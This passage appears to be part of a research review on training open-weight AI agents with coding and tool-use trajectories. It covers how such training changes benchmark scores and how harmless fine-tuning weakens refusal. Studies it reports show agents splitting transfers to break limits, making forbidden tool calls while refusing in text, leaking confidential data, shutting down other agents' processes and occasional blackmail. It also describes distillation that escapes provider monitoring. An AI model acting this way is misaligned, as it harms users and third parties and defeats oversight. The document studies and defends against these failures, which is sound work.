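In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) asked how much of the work requires running code. Setting up a software project so that its tests run is slow and often fails, which limits how many tasks a dataset can include. They therefore had an open-weight teacher model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, fix problems only by reading and editing files, and collected 300,000 of these trajectories. They then added 13,000 in which the teacher could run the code, but did not check whether it had solved the tasks in this smaller set.

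The 32-billion-parameter student solved 57.5% of SWE-bench Verified after the first stage and 62.2% after the second. Skipping the first stage lowered the final score to 55.7%. The first stage helped more on a test in other programming languages, raising the score from 30.8% to 44.1%, even though the trajectories came from Python projects. Even the 7-billion-parameter version solved 52.7% of SWE-bench Verified. A public archive of code changes and a capable teacher model are thus enough to produce useful training material.

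*Rufus-Air* shows what a late stage of agent training can add to an already good model. Chang and colleagues trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air in eight stages. One stage used about 2,000 tasks in simulated services, such as creating a playlist in a music app, and a program checked the final state of the service's database. This stage raised the model's score on Tau2-Retail, a test of serving simulated shop customers, from 74.0% to 83.8%. The next stage, for coding agents, raised the SWE-bench Verified score from 65.6% to 67.8%, but the finished model scored 65.6% again. The computing budget limited how long the team could run the coding stage, so more training might have produced a larger gain.

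A more informative comparison is with the developer's own post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air, which scored 50.6% in the same tests, 15 points lower than the finished model. Using data that was already public, outsiders had drawn considerably more ability out of the same public base model than its developer had. They needed 512 graphics processors for the imitation stage, so this was a project for a well-funded team.

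| Work | Starting model | Training added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5,016 trajectories from a closed teacher | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Golubev and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | Its own successes, then reinforcement learning | 11.4% | 39.0% |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Trajectories from a teacher | 22.0% | 64.0% |
| Ludwig and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 313,000 trajectories from an open teacher | 6.2% | 62.2% |
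| Chang and colleagues, coding-agent stage | *Rufus-Air* before that stage | Reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tasks | 65.6% | 67.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Reinforcement learning on 2,699 tasks | 64.0% | 70.4% |

The rows use different scaffolds, so they are a poor guide to which recipe is best. The last figure slightly overstates the result because it is the highest of 26 measurements during training; the final one was 68.6%. Older models gained between about 28 and 56 points, while those that started above 60% gained only a few. Developers now include agent trajectories in earlier stages of training, so current models have probably learned much of this already, and someone who downloads one today gets most of the skill without any further training.

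### Which habits change

*LEGO-RL* gives an unusually detailed account of how an agent's behaviour changes during training. Du and colleagues compared 420 trajectories from the beginning of training in the OpenHands scaffold with 420 from the end, and classified the actions with a fixed program instead of a language model. They calculated the last two rows of the table from repeated attempts in the first and last thirds of training.

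| Behaviour | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Rereads a file after editing it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the project's tests | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Files examined before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Reproduces the fault before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Tool calls with a faulty format | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| At least one of eight attempts succeeds | 83.2% | 87.9% |
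| All eight attempts succeed | 28.3% | 39.4% |

The agent became more careful. It looked at twice as many files before changing anything and almost always checked its edits. Recovery from errors hardly improved. Among runs in which a command failed, the share that succeeded rose by only 2.9 percentage points, possibly because the reward comes only at the end of a run and isn't tied to the step at which the agent recovered.

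The agent also worked for longer, averaging 83.1 turns per task instead of 46.6. However, the share of SWE-bench Verified runs that used up their budget in unproductive loops rose from 1.6% to 5.4%. Response length grew much less in the Claude Code scaffold, so the change depends partly on the software around the model. The researchers trained only once in each scaffold, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if they repeated the training.

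### One success or consistent success

In the last two rows of the table, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and reliability is the chance that all k succeed. The two are equal when k = 1, and most headline scores use k = 1.

Suppose an agent attempts a task 12 times and succeeds in 9 of them, and someone picks five of the 12 runs at random. Only three runs failed, so any five must include a success, and pass@5 is 100%. There are 792 ways to pick five runs from 12, and 126 of them contain only successes, so reliability is 126/792, or about 16%. In general, for n recorded runs with c successes,

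pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)  and  reliability = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The certainty in this example applies to the 12 recorded runs. Five fresh attempts by an agent with a true success rate of 75% would all fail about once in a thousand times.

Someone who wants to misuse an agent may need it to succeed only once, while a company that lets an agent change its software unattended cares about reliability, because each failure may break something. A person who has downloaded the model can retry as often as their hardware allows, and no provider sees the failed attempts. If each try independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 88%.

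Retrying can help less than the success rate on a single try suggests, because some tasks remain out of reach however often the agent tries. In experiments by Golubev and colleagues, the original model solved 11.4% of the tasks on one try and 31.0% within ten. If every task had had an 11.4% chance of being solved on each try, ten tries would have solved about 70%.

A user who runs an agent many times must also be able to tell which attempts succeeded. Ludwig and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter agent solved 79.8% of tasks at least once in 32 attempts. When another model had to choose the best attempt without seeing the official tests, its choice was correct for at most 64.6% of tasks. An attacker can easily tell when they have gained access to an account, but a person without expertise may be unable to tell whether a chemical procedure would work. Failed attempts against a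 real target can also alert its owner, though an attacker may be able to practise on a private copy of the software first.

Training on coding and tool use mostly makes a strong model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes. In *LEGO-RL*, reliability over eight attempts rose by 11.1 points, while pass@8, the share of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts, rose by only 4.7. In *Rufus-Air*, reinforcement learning on programming problems added 7.3 points to pass@1 and 2.3 to pass@8. Greater consistency is less useful to a misuser who is willing to keep retrying than to a business.

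This training can raise both pass@1 and pass@10 for a weaker model. The pass@10 of Golubev and colleagues' model rose from 31.0% to 58.4%, as large an increase as in its pass@1. Their comparison also included OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b without this training. It solved 22.8% of the tasks on one try, against 39.0% for the trained model, but both models solved 58.4% with ten tries. Comparing the two on first attempts alone would therefore underestimate what gpt-oss-120b could do for a user willing to retry.

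### Distillation from closed models into open weights

The *SWE-smith* student learned from trajectories produced by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model. This kind of distillation needs only the teacher's output text, not its weights. Training raised the student's score on SWE-bench Verified from 6.8% to 40.2%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to the teacher, which scored 58.2% in the same scaffold. Anyone could then download the student's weights and use them without the monitoring and account controls that apply to the teacher.

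Providers can't easily stop such distillation by screening individual requests, because each one asks for help with an ordinary bug and they have no reason to refuse it. They can look for unusual volume, but 17,906 attempts spread over many accounts might look much like normal business use.

Restricting access to closed models would leave other sources of training trajectories. Kimi K3 and Qwen3-Coder-480B are strong teachers with public weights, and the student that Ludwig and colleagues trained scored within about seven points of its teacher's 69.6%. Published trajectories also keep circulating. Every demonstration in the imitation stage of *Rufus-Air* came from 17 public datasets, several of which contained the output of models such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss, so Chang and colleagues did not have to run a teacher themselves.

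A student model does not learn everything its teacher can do. Ludwig and colleagues warn that the student probably inherits the teacher's errors and that the teacher's ability partly limits the student's. The student's existing skills also matter. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first trained a 72-billion-parameter model on separate skills such as finding the faulty file, editing code and writing tests. About 5,000 public trajectories were then enough for the model to solve 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified as an agent. Trajectories partly teach a model how to combine skills it already has.

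### Why the same skills serve good and bad ends

The imitation loss and the reward both strengthen a model's ability to navigate unfamiliar code, give correct commands, interpret the results and keep going for dozens of steps. Neither contains anything about the purpose of a task, and these abilities are needed both to repair a system and to break into one. The break-in at Hugging Face took thousands of actions, and a model that lost track after twenty steps would have been of little use for it. Defenders also benefit from agents that can work through long tasks when they use them to search their own software for weaknesses.

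Results in other programming languages and in simulated shops suggest that the skills carry over to some tasks outside the training data. But they can also depend on the software that runs the agent. Du and colleagues tested another developer's coding model, which beat its base model by 3.4 points in Claude Code but fell 0.4 points behind it in OpenHands. None of these benchmarks measures intrusion, so a 30-point gain in bug fixing doesn't imply an equal gain in hacking. The effect of training directly on attacks is a separate question, and so is whether a more skilful agent remains as willing to refuse.

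## Whether demonstrations of harmless tasks weaken refusal

A company that trains an open-weight model on its own bug fixes needs to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests afterwards. Testing this in ordinary conversation is unreliable, because many models refuse a request in words but carry it out when they have tools. Tests with tools can also mislead, because an agent that attempts something harmful and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Training on demonstrations makes agents more skilful, so they may complete more harmful tasks even if they refuse as often as before.

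### Refusal in conversation and with tools

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, compared the same models with and without tools. They asked Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B to transfer money under a rule that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. When Llama could only reply in text, it never suggested breaking the rule. With a transfer tool, it broke or tried to break the rule in 63% of plain requests and in 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. In one example, a model asked to move $2,000 cited the limit when it had no tool, but made two transfers of $1,000 when it had one.

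Mistral's results were more mixed. With the tool, it followed the rule on every plain request but broke it on 76% of the "internal adjustment" requests. When the request described an emergency, it broke the rule 18% of the time with or without the tool. The paper's abstract wrongly describes both models as fully compliant in text. The requests were innocent in themselves, so the experiment measures how well a model follows a rule more than whether it refuses to help a criminal.

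Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested seven open-weight models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, on 296 openly harmful requests. Each request came with a link to a relevant web page and a tool for opening it. Depending on the model, the agent opened the page for 8% to 90% of the requests. In 33.6% of those cases, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn. Opening a web page does little damage, but a tool that sends messages or payments would already have acted by the time the user read the refusal.

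Counting only tool calls can also understate harm. Mistral-7B opened the page for only 7.8% of the requests, but it often answered from what it had learned in training, and 67.2% of its responses were harmful.

Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026) extends the comparison to larger models, including closed ones. The researchers gave six models simulated tools for reading confidential records and made requests that should not have led the models to use those records. Most of the requests included a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. But Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

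A model that seldom uses its tools has some accidental protection against misuse. Training on agent trajectories teaches the model to use its tools readily, so it could lose that protection even if it recognises harmful requests as well as before.

A safety instruction in the prompt helps, but not reliably. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, GPT-5.2 avoided forbidden calls in 31% of runs without the instruction and 73% with it. Even with the instruction, the six models tested produced 219 runs in which the agent made a forbidden call but refused in its final text.

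The gap between refusal in conversation and refusal during tool use varies a great deal. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. Adding tools raised the average rate of failed refusals from 40.7% to 47.7% for open-weight models and from 22.1% to 26.3% for closed ones. These increases are much smaller than those in the money-transfer experiment, so a developer can't estimate an agent's refusal rate by applying a standard correction to its chat score, and has to test the agent with the tools it will actually have.

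### Agents too clumsy to do harm

*OPENAGENTSAFETY* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks involving a browser, a command line, files and simulated colleagues. Each task contained a point at which the agent could do something unsafe. Between 35% and 49% of runs failed before reaching that point, often because the agent could not log in or navigate a website. In the remaining runs, the rate of unsafe behavior ranged from 49% (Claude Sonnet 4) to 73% (o3-mini).

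Including runs that fail before the risky point can reverse a safety comparison between models. Among runs that reached that point, DeepSeek-R1 behaved unsafely in 63% and GPT-5 in 53%. Across all runs, DeepSeek-R1 looks slightly safer, with unsafe behavior in about 32% against 34% for GPT-5, because it is less capable and failed early much more often.

Some widely used benchmarks have this flaw. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks with several steps and scores how much of each task it completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this score doesn't count refusals separately, so an agent that fails halfway gets credit for safety. Of the 18 models they compared, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored as the safest. Competence doesn't explain the whole ranking, because Mistral-Nemo did even worse on a test of scientific knowledge but scored among the least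 safe.

An agent that is safe only because it lacks the skill to carry out harmful tasks is a poor starting point for further training. Its refusals may already be weak, and this would become apparent if its skills improved.

### Five models before and after training

The most direct evidence on harmless demonstrations comes from Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*. They trained two versions of each of three open-weight models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GLM-4-9B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct). One version was trained on demonstrations of using websites, and the other on CodeActInstruct, a set of demonstrations in which an agent solves problems by writing and running code. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-flash, on the code data through the developers' services. None of the data was meant to teach harmful behaviour.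 Training for the open-weight models made only one pass through the data.

The researchers measured ordinary web skills with 165 tasks from WebArena-Lite, such as updating account details or planning a route. They measured coding skills with 124 simulated household chores that the agent completed by writing short programs.

To test safety on the web, the researchers built WebDojo, a set of seven imitation websites including a shop, a forum and an email service. It has 70 harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods or posting abuse, and 70 similar harmless ones. The main results use 63 of the harmful tasks. For code, the researchers used 2,085 tasks from RedCode-Exec, which asks an agent to do things like delete system files or send private data to a server.

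Each cell in the table below gives the figures before and after training. The last column, calculated from the two columns to its left, shows how often the agent completed a harmful task when it did not refuse.

| Model and type of task | Success on harmless tasks | Attack success rate | Refusal rate | Attack success when not refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.42% → 22.42% | 23.81% → 61.90% | 31.75% → 7.94% | 35% → 67% |
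| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.45% → 16.97% | 26.98% → 53.97% | 3.17% → 4.76% | 28% → 57% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.03% → 7.27% | 14.29% → 57.14% | 3.17% → 12.70% | 15% → 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 71.77% → 71.77% | 43.38% → 66.06% | 15.17% → 2.60% | 51% → 68% |
| GLM-4-9B, code | 22.58% → 72.58% | 63.29% → 72.39% | 13.70% → 1.48% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 70.16% → 85.48% | 58.33% → 86.02% | 6.02% → 3.10% | 62% → 89% |
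| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.12% → 70.16% | 30.09% → 41.96% | 40.05% → 37.01% | 50% → 67% |
| Gemini-2.0-flash, code | 50.80% → 83.87% | 50.23% → 77.82% | 19.86% → 3.15% | 63% → 80% |

Attack success rose in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 43 percentage points, and refusal fell in six. Hahm and colleagues conclude that training on harmless tasks makes agents more likely to carry out harmful tasks and less likely to refuse them.

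Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent or imprecise. The main results give a trained Llama web agent an attack success rate of 61.90% and a refusal rate of 7.94%, but elsewhere the paper reports 76.2% and no refusals. It also gives two scores for the trained Llama code agent on household chores, 71.77% and 84.3%, so that agent's apparent lack of improvement on harmless tasks may not be real. With 63 web tasks, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 12 points. The large increases in attack success are well outside that margin, but small changes in refusal on the web are not.

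The web test's instructions also discouraged refusal, telling the agent to "try your best not to reject user's demand". This may help explain why GLM and Qwen refused only two of the 63 harmful tasks before training. The instruction is realistic, since a company could well use a similar one, but with so few refusals to begin with, the test is a poor way to detect a loss of refusal.

### More skill or less reluctance

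Training can raise attack success by making an agent more competent or by making it more willing to attempt harmful tasks. If R is the refusal rate and C is the share of tasks it completes when it doesn't refuse, then

attack success rate = (1 − R) × C.

A fall in R suggests the agent has become more willing. A rise in C usually reflects more skill, though it can also partly reflect more willingness, since an agent may avoid a task without openly refusing.

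Before training, Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks, refused 2 and did neither in the other 52. After training, it completed 36, refused 8 and did neither in 19. Its attack success rate rose from 14.29% to 57.14% even though it refused more often, because it completed more of the tasks it attempted.

The original Qwen was probably bad at operating websites in general, since it completed only 3.03% of the harmless WebArena-Lite tasks. Training raised that score only to 7.27%, a much smaller gain than on harmful tasks. But WebArena-Lite requires long sequences of actions on realistic sites, whereas WebDojo's harmful tasks take at most four steps. Learning to write commands in the right format could be enough to complete many of them.

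Llama's web results reflect both greater skill and greater willingness. Its completed tasks rose from 15 to 39, while its refusals fell from 20 to 5. It would have completed about 29 tasks if only its success on the tasks it didn't refuse had improved, and about 20 if only its refusals had fallen. Skill therefore appears to account for more of the increase than willingness, even in the case where refusals fell most. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the tasks Llama originally refused were about as difficult as the others.

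GLM's result on code is the clearest sign of greater willingness. It completed 73% of the harmful tasks it didn't refuse both before and after training, so the 9-point rise in attack success came from the fall in its refusal rate, from 13.70% to 1.48%. Gemini's refusal rate also fell, from 19.86% to 3.15%. But GPT-4o-mini's fell by only 3 points while its score on household chores rose by 29 points, so a large gain in skill doesn't have to come with a large loss of refusal.

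Ordinary demonstrations can therefore weaken refusal, but attack success rates overstate the effect. An agent that completes more harmful tasks is more dangerous to potential victims whatever the cause, but the cause matters to the developer. Restoring the original refusal rate would undo most of the damage to GLM's code agent and almost none of the damage to Qwen's web agent, which had hardly refused anything to begin with.

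All three open-weight models are small and date from 2024, so these experiments can't show how much refusal would weaken in a much larger, current model, especially one whose developer included agent trajectories in its safety training.

### How the first words of a reply change

Hahm and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal largely to the opening of the reply. Each token affects those that follow, so a reply that starts "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal. Every refusal by the original Llama on WebDojo started with "I cannot", and 86% of its refusals on RedCode-Exec started with "I can't".

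In web demonstrations, the agent typically starts by naming a button or link and then gives a command to click it. The imitation loss makes this kind of opening more likely, and because all the probabilities must add up to one, other openings, including refusals, become less likely. This can happen even if every demonstration is harmless, because they all answer instructions with actions rather than refusals.

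A small change in token probabilities can determine whether a model refuses. Suppose a model given a harmful request assigns a 50% probability to "I", the start of a refusal, and 40% to the start of a command. If training changes these to 40% and 50%, a program that always picks the most likely token will switch from refusing every time to acting every time. Hahm and colleagues always picked the most likely token in their tests, and they found that after training, Llama gave much higher probabilities to openings that led into the task.

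To test this explanation, they forced the trained Llama agent to begin every reply with "I can't". Refusals of harmful web tasks rose from 0% to 100%, but success on harmless web tasks fell from 22.4% to 10.3%. On harmful code tasks, refusals rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, and the attack success rate was still 48.1%. The opening words thus influenced the web agent much more than the code agent.

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) found another case in which refusals did not last. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on harmful examples and examined 68 harmful requests to which it still had a 60% to 90% probability of opening with a refusal. For 52 of these requests, the model started to refuse but went on to write harmful content. This training was much more adversarial than training on bug fixes, but the result shows that a safeguard has to protect the whole refusal,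 not just its first words.

Models can also keep information about harm after they stop refusing. Tian and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of three models to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers remained highly accurate after the models underwent harmful training, even though the models then complied with about 97% of the harmful requests in one test. Hahm and colleagues similarly found that their trained agents still reacted internally to phrases such as "hacking tools", but the signal associated with refusal was weak at the point where the reply began. The agents could apparently still distinguish harmful requests, but this information no longer affected their replies in the same way.

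Strengthening the internal signal directly suppresses harmless actions along with harmful ones. When Hahm and colleagues did this to the Llama web agent, it refused 96% of harmful tasks but also 98% of harmless ones. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) reports a related problem in versions of Mistral, Gemma and Llama, where the strongest usable setting eliminated 82% to 90% of harmless tool calls.

Harmless training data other than agent demonstrations may also weaken refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose solutions, like agent demonstrations, never begin with a refusal. The weakness may come from narrow training in general, though an agent that no longer refuses can do more harm than a model that only solves equations.

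### Harmless tool-use data and leaked secrets

Harmless demonstrations may also change what an agent does on its own initiative. In July 2026, Dixit's *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* examined this in Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model than the ones Hahm and colleagues trained. Dixit fine-tuned copies on sets of about 1,000 tool-use trajectories, then ran each copy 1,000 times through a fictional scenario in which it could leak confidential information.

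| Training data | Runs in which the agent leaked information |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6% |
| ToolACE, a public tool-use dataset | 7.3% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |
| Harmless trajectories written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Trajectories with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same trajectories with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |

The harmful actions included shutting down another agent's process and using resources without permission. Removing them from the data made almost no difference. Dixit calls this phantom transfer, meaning that something about how a model was told to write the trajectories affects the student even after the visible harmful steps are gone. The cause could be the choice of tool names, the order of the actions or something else, and the experiment doesn't show which.

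The results from harmless data are more worrying for an honest developer. Leaking more than tripled after training on the Gemini trajectories, although none of their instructions were harmful. Claude's trajectories for the same tasks had a smaller effect, and the public dataset had the smallest. A developer who only searches a dataset for harmful actions would miss these differences.

These figures don't measure refusal directly, because leaking a secret is different from agreeing to a harmful request. Training could also have made the model more likely to use any tool, including one that leaked information. The effect was also narrow, since the trained models never schemed in a separate set of tests, and blackmail stayed below 3%.

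Dixit used only one version of the leaking scenario, so the percentages could change with different wording. The trajectories also contained no written reasoning, unlike those that most developers use. Dixit designed the trajectories to resemble the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but the models only imitated them, so the experiment does not show what reinforcement learning itself would do.

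### What an honest developer can do

The simplest precaution is to repeat the safety tests after training, with the agent's real tools and instructions. If refusals have fallen, the developer can add a safety instruction to the prompt. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, adding a warning, a more restrictive description of the tool, or both reduced how often models opened the page for harmful requests by an average of 14.2 percentage points. With both, the models still opened the page for 6% to 72% of those requests.

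A developer can also mix examples of refusal into the training data. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 ordinary requests with helpful answers. None of the examples involved tools. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by between 20 and 62 points while the models continued to use the tool for at least 95% of harmless requests. A fourth became safer but less useful, and the training disrupted tool use altogether in the other three. This method is easy to try, but the developer has to check that the agent still works. Refusals that take place in an agent's usual setting might work better.

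Hahm and colleagues propose Prefix Injection Guard (PING), which adds a sentence to the start of the agent's reply without changing the model's weights. The sentence states, in effect, that the agent will help with useful tasks and refuse harmful ones. GPT-4o generates several candidate sentences, and a program scores each by how many harmless tasks the agent attempts and how many harmful ones it refuses. GPT-4o then uses the best ones as examples for the next round. Good sentences usually appear within three or four rounds, so the search takes little compute.

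With PING, the Llama web agent refused 79.37% of harmful tasks, and its attack success rate fell to 9.52%. Putting a similar sentence at the end of the user's request instead raised refusals to only 14.29%. On average, PING raised refusal by 68.3 points for the three web agents and 44.6 points for the five code agents, and reduced success on harmless tasks by 1.8 points in each group. The code figures include the two closed models. The researchers could not control how those models' replies began, so they put the sentence after the user's request.

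Code agents were harder to protect. Llama still refused only 35.6% of harmful code tasks, and Qwen refused 30%. Adding WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies, raised Llama's refusal rate only to 39.1%.

PING may also hinder legitimate users more than the tests suggest. The harmless code tasks were household chores such as cooling a pan, which are easy to tell apart from an order to delete system files. System administrators sometimes have good reasons to delete such files or open a network port. PING might block that work, and these tests would not detect it.

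SafeHold, the method that Tian and colleagues developed, protects refusals while training is under way. Before training starts, the developer chooses eight harmful requests and writes one standard refusal. At every update, the training procedure then reduces the sum

L = L_task + 0.6 × L_first + 1.0 × L_refusal.

L_task is the usual imitation loss on the new training data. L_first measures how much the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply to the eight requests differ from the original model's. L_refusal measures how unlikely each token of the standard refusal is under the model. The model can therefore learn the new material, but its loss increases if it becomes less likely to refuse.

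Tian and colleagues tested SafeHold by training five models on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Without SafeHold, the trained models complied with an average of 95.08% of harmful coding requests. With it, they complied with 23.05%, less than half the original models' 52.03%. Protecting only the first token of the refusal left the figure at 61.68%, which confirms that protecting the rest of the refusal matters a lot.

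Models with SafeHold refused only 2.73% of harmless requests and solved more ordinary programming problems than unprotected models. The main drawbacks are the extra computation at every update and the need to choose the weights in the formula carefully. For example, doubling the weight on L_refusal raised DeepSeek-Coder's average attack success rate from about 35% to 59%. Protection also varied between models, and Mistral still complied with 45% of the requests in one test.

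These results may not carry over to agents. Tian and colleagues tested single answers, not long tasks with tools, and their training examples were at most 512 tokens long, while Hahm and colleagues allowed up to 16,384 tokens per trajectory. The eight requests would be a sensible starting point for an agent developer only if some of them involved tools.

Both methods depend on the cooperation of whoever runs or trains the model. PING's sentence is part of the scaffold, so a hostile user who has downloaded the weights can leave it out. SafeHold works only if the person training the model includes the two extra terms. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own computers can require them, but it can't impose them on someone training a downloaded copy. A hostile user can also remove refusals deliberately, using more direct methods than training on harmless tasks.

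### An experiment to separate skill from willingness

A better experiment would give the agent pairs of tasks that need the same skills, one harmful and one harmless. For instance, the agent might post an insult or a compliment on the same forum, or send a file to an intruder or to its owner. According to *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026), AgentHarm and another benchmark, SafeArena, already include such pairs. Researchers would run both versions before and after training, with the same tools and instructions.

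The share of harmful tasks the agent completes (H), divided by the share of harmless tasks it completes (S), roughly measures how readily it complies with harmful requests. Suppose training raises S from 20% to 60% and H from 10% to 30%. The ratio stays at 0.5, so the increase in H reflects greater skill rather than weaker refusal. If H had risen to 54% instead, the ratio would have risen to 0.9, and training would have removed most of the agent's tendency to refuse.

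WebDojo could already support much of this experiment, because its harmful tasks have harmless counterparts. The trained Qwen agent completed 75.5% of the harmless tasks and 57.1% of the harmful ones, a ratio of 0.76. The original Qwen completed 14.29% of the harmful tasks, but Hahm and colleagues don't report its completion rate on the harmless ones. If that rate was about 19%, the ratio was also 0.76 before training, and the agent's willingness did not change. If it was 40%, the ratio was 0.36 before training, and training made the agent much more willing, even though it openly refused more often afterward.

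The ratio is unreliable when the original agent can do almost nothing, because a few lucky runs would change it greatly. A second test could address this by starting every agent just as it faces the risky choice. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that operate phones in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*. They collected 700 such moments, for example a payment screen when the user had only asked to download a song, and recorded whether the agent's next action was safe, unsafe or useless.

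On this test, AutoGLM, a small phone agent, acted unsafely in 9.5% of cases, close to Claude Opus 4.6's 7.9%. But AutoGLM took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases and did nothing useful in 71.5%, while Claude took the safe action in 57.9%. Running the same test before and after training would show whether training had turned the useless actions into safe or unsafe ones.

The experiment would also need several training runs per model, since a single run can't show how much the results vary by chance. One group of copies would train on agent demonstrations, a second on the same amount of mathematics, and a third on agent demonstrations with some refusals mixed in. Comparing the first two would show whether agent training damages refusal more than other narrow training does, and the third would show how much of that damage a developer could avoid by adding refusals to the data.

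## Whether preference training and reinforcement learning preserve safety

After training on harmless demonstrations, most of the agents that Hahm and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful requests. Developers often then use preference training or reinforcement learning, and two studies seem to disagree about whether these methods preserve safety. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (Yang, Padarha and colleagues, 2025) found that rewarding agents for answering harmless questions made them much more willing to search for harmful material. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found that agents kept most of their safety through later training for helpfulness.

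### Unchanged refusals and less safe searches

Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four open-weight models to answer difficult factual questions with a search tool. The models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. All four had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and the output had the right format. The agents searched either a 2018 copy of Wikipedia or the live web.

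The researchers then gave the original and trained models harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and fake news. A judge model scored how firmly each model refused, how safe its whole response was, and how safe each search query was. On a sample of 100 requests, its scores closely matched human scores.

In ordinary use, the trained models' refusal scores stayed within one point of the originals'. When asked how to launder money, a trained Qwen model refused and searched for the consequences of money laundering instead. When the researchers led the models to search before they could refuse, the safety of the search queries fell by up to 68.6% in the Qwen models and 69.6% in the Llama model. In the money-laundering example, the original Qwen model searched safely and stopped, while the trained one made three harmful searches, each about a different step of the crime.

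The original models also became less safe when led to search first, so the training does not account for the whole drop. But the trained models did worse than the originals in both families, at every size and with both kinds of search. Their refusal scores fell by at most 23.8%, far less than the safety of their queries, so a test that measured only refusals would have missed most of the decline in safety. Even without being led to search first, the trained Llama model produced harmful queries in 57.1% of cases on the live web, although its refusal score had not dropped.

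In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect in ordinary use. They trained Qwen2.5 agents only to answer questions correctly, then tested them on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the share of harmful outputs rose from 27.3% to 36.3% for the 7-billion-parameter agent and from 52.7% to 63.5% for the 3-billion-parameter agent.

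With group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task, the larger agent's harmful outputs instead fell to 20.0%. Yang and colleagues, however, had found GRPO more damaging than PPO, so the algorithm alone is a poor guide to safety. Zhan and colleagues found GRPO unstable and used a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, which may explain the difference.

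### How the reward changes the searches

A query that closely follows the wording of a question often finds the answer, so the reward encourages agents to write such queries. This habit is useful for harmless questions, but given a harmful request, the agent searches for exactly the harmful information. The original model's earlier training had taught it to rephrase such requests as something safer. Over 200 training steps, Yang and colleagues found that the agents answered more questions correctly, but their queries became less safe when the agents were led to search first.

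Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a formula that helps explain when this should happen. Suppose a model can respond to a prompt in several ways. Let p(r) be the original probability of response type r, and g(r) its chance of earning the reward. If training maximizes the reward while penalizing movement away from the original model, the best possible new probabilities are

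p*(r) = p(r) · exp(g(r)/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. As an invented example, suppose an agent copies the user's wording in half its queries and rephrases it in the other half. Copying leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and rephrasing 40%. With β = 0.1, training would raise the share of copied queries from 50% to 88%.

If s(r) is the safety of each response type and w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), average safety changes by

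Cov(s, w) / E(w)

where Cov measures how far safety and w rise and fall together, and E(w) is the average of w, both under the original probabilities. If safety has no connection with success, the covariance is zero and training leaves average safety unchanged. If the less safe responses succeed more often, the covariance is negative and safety falls.

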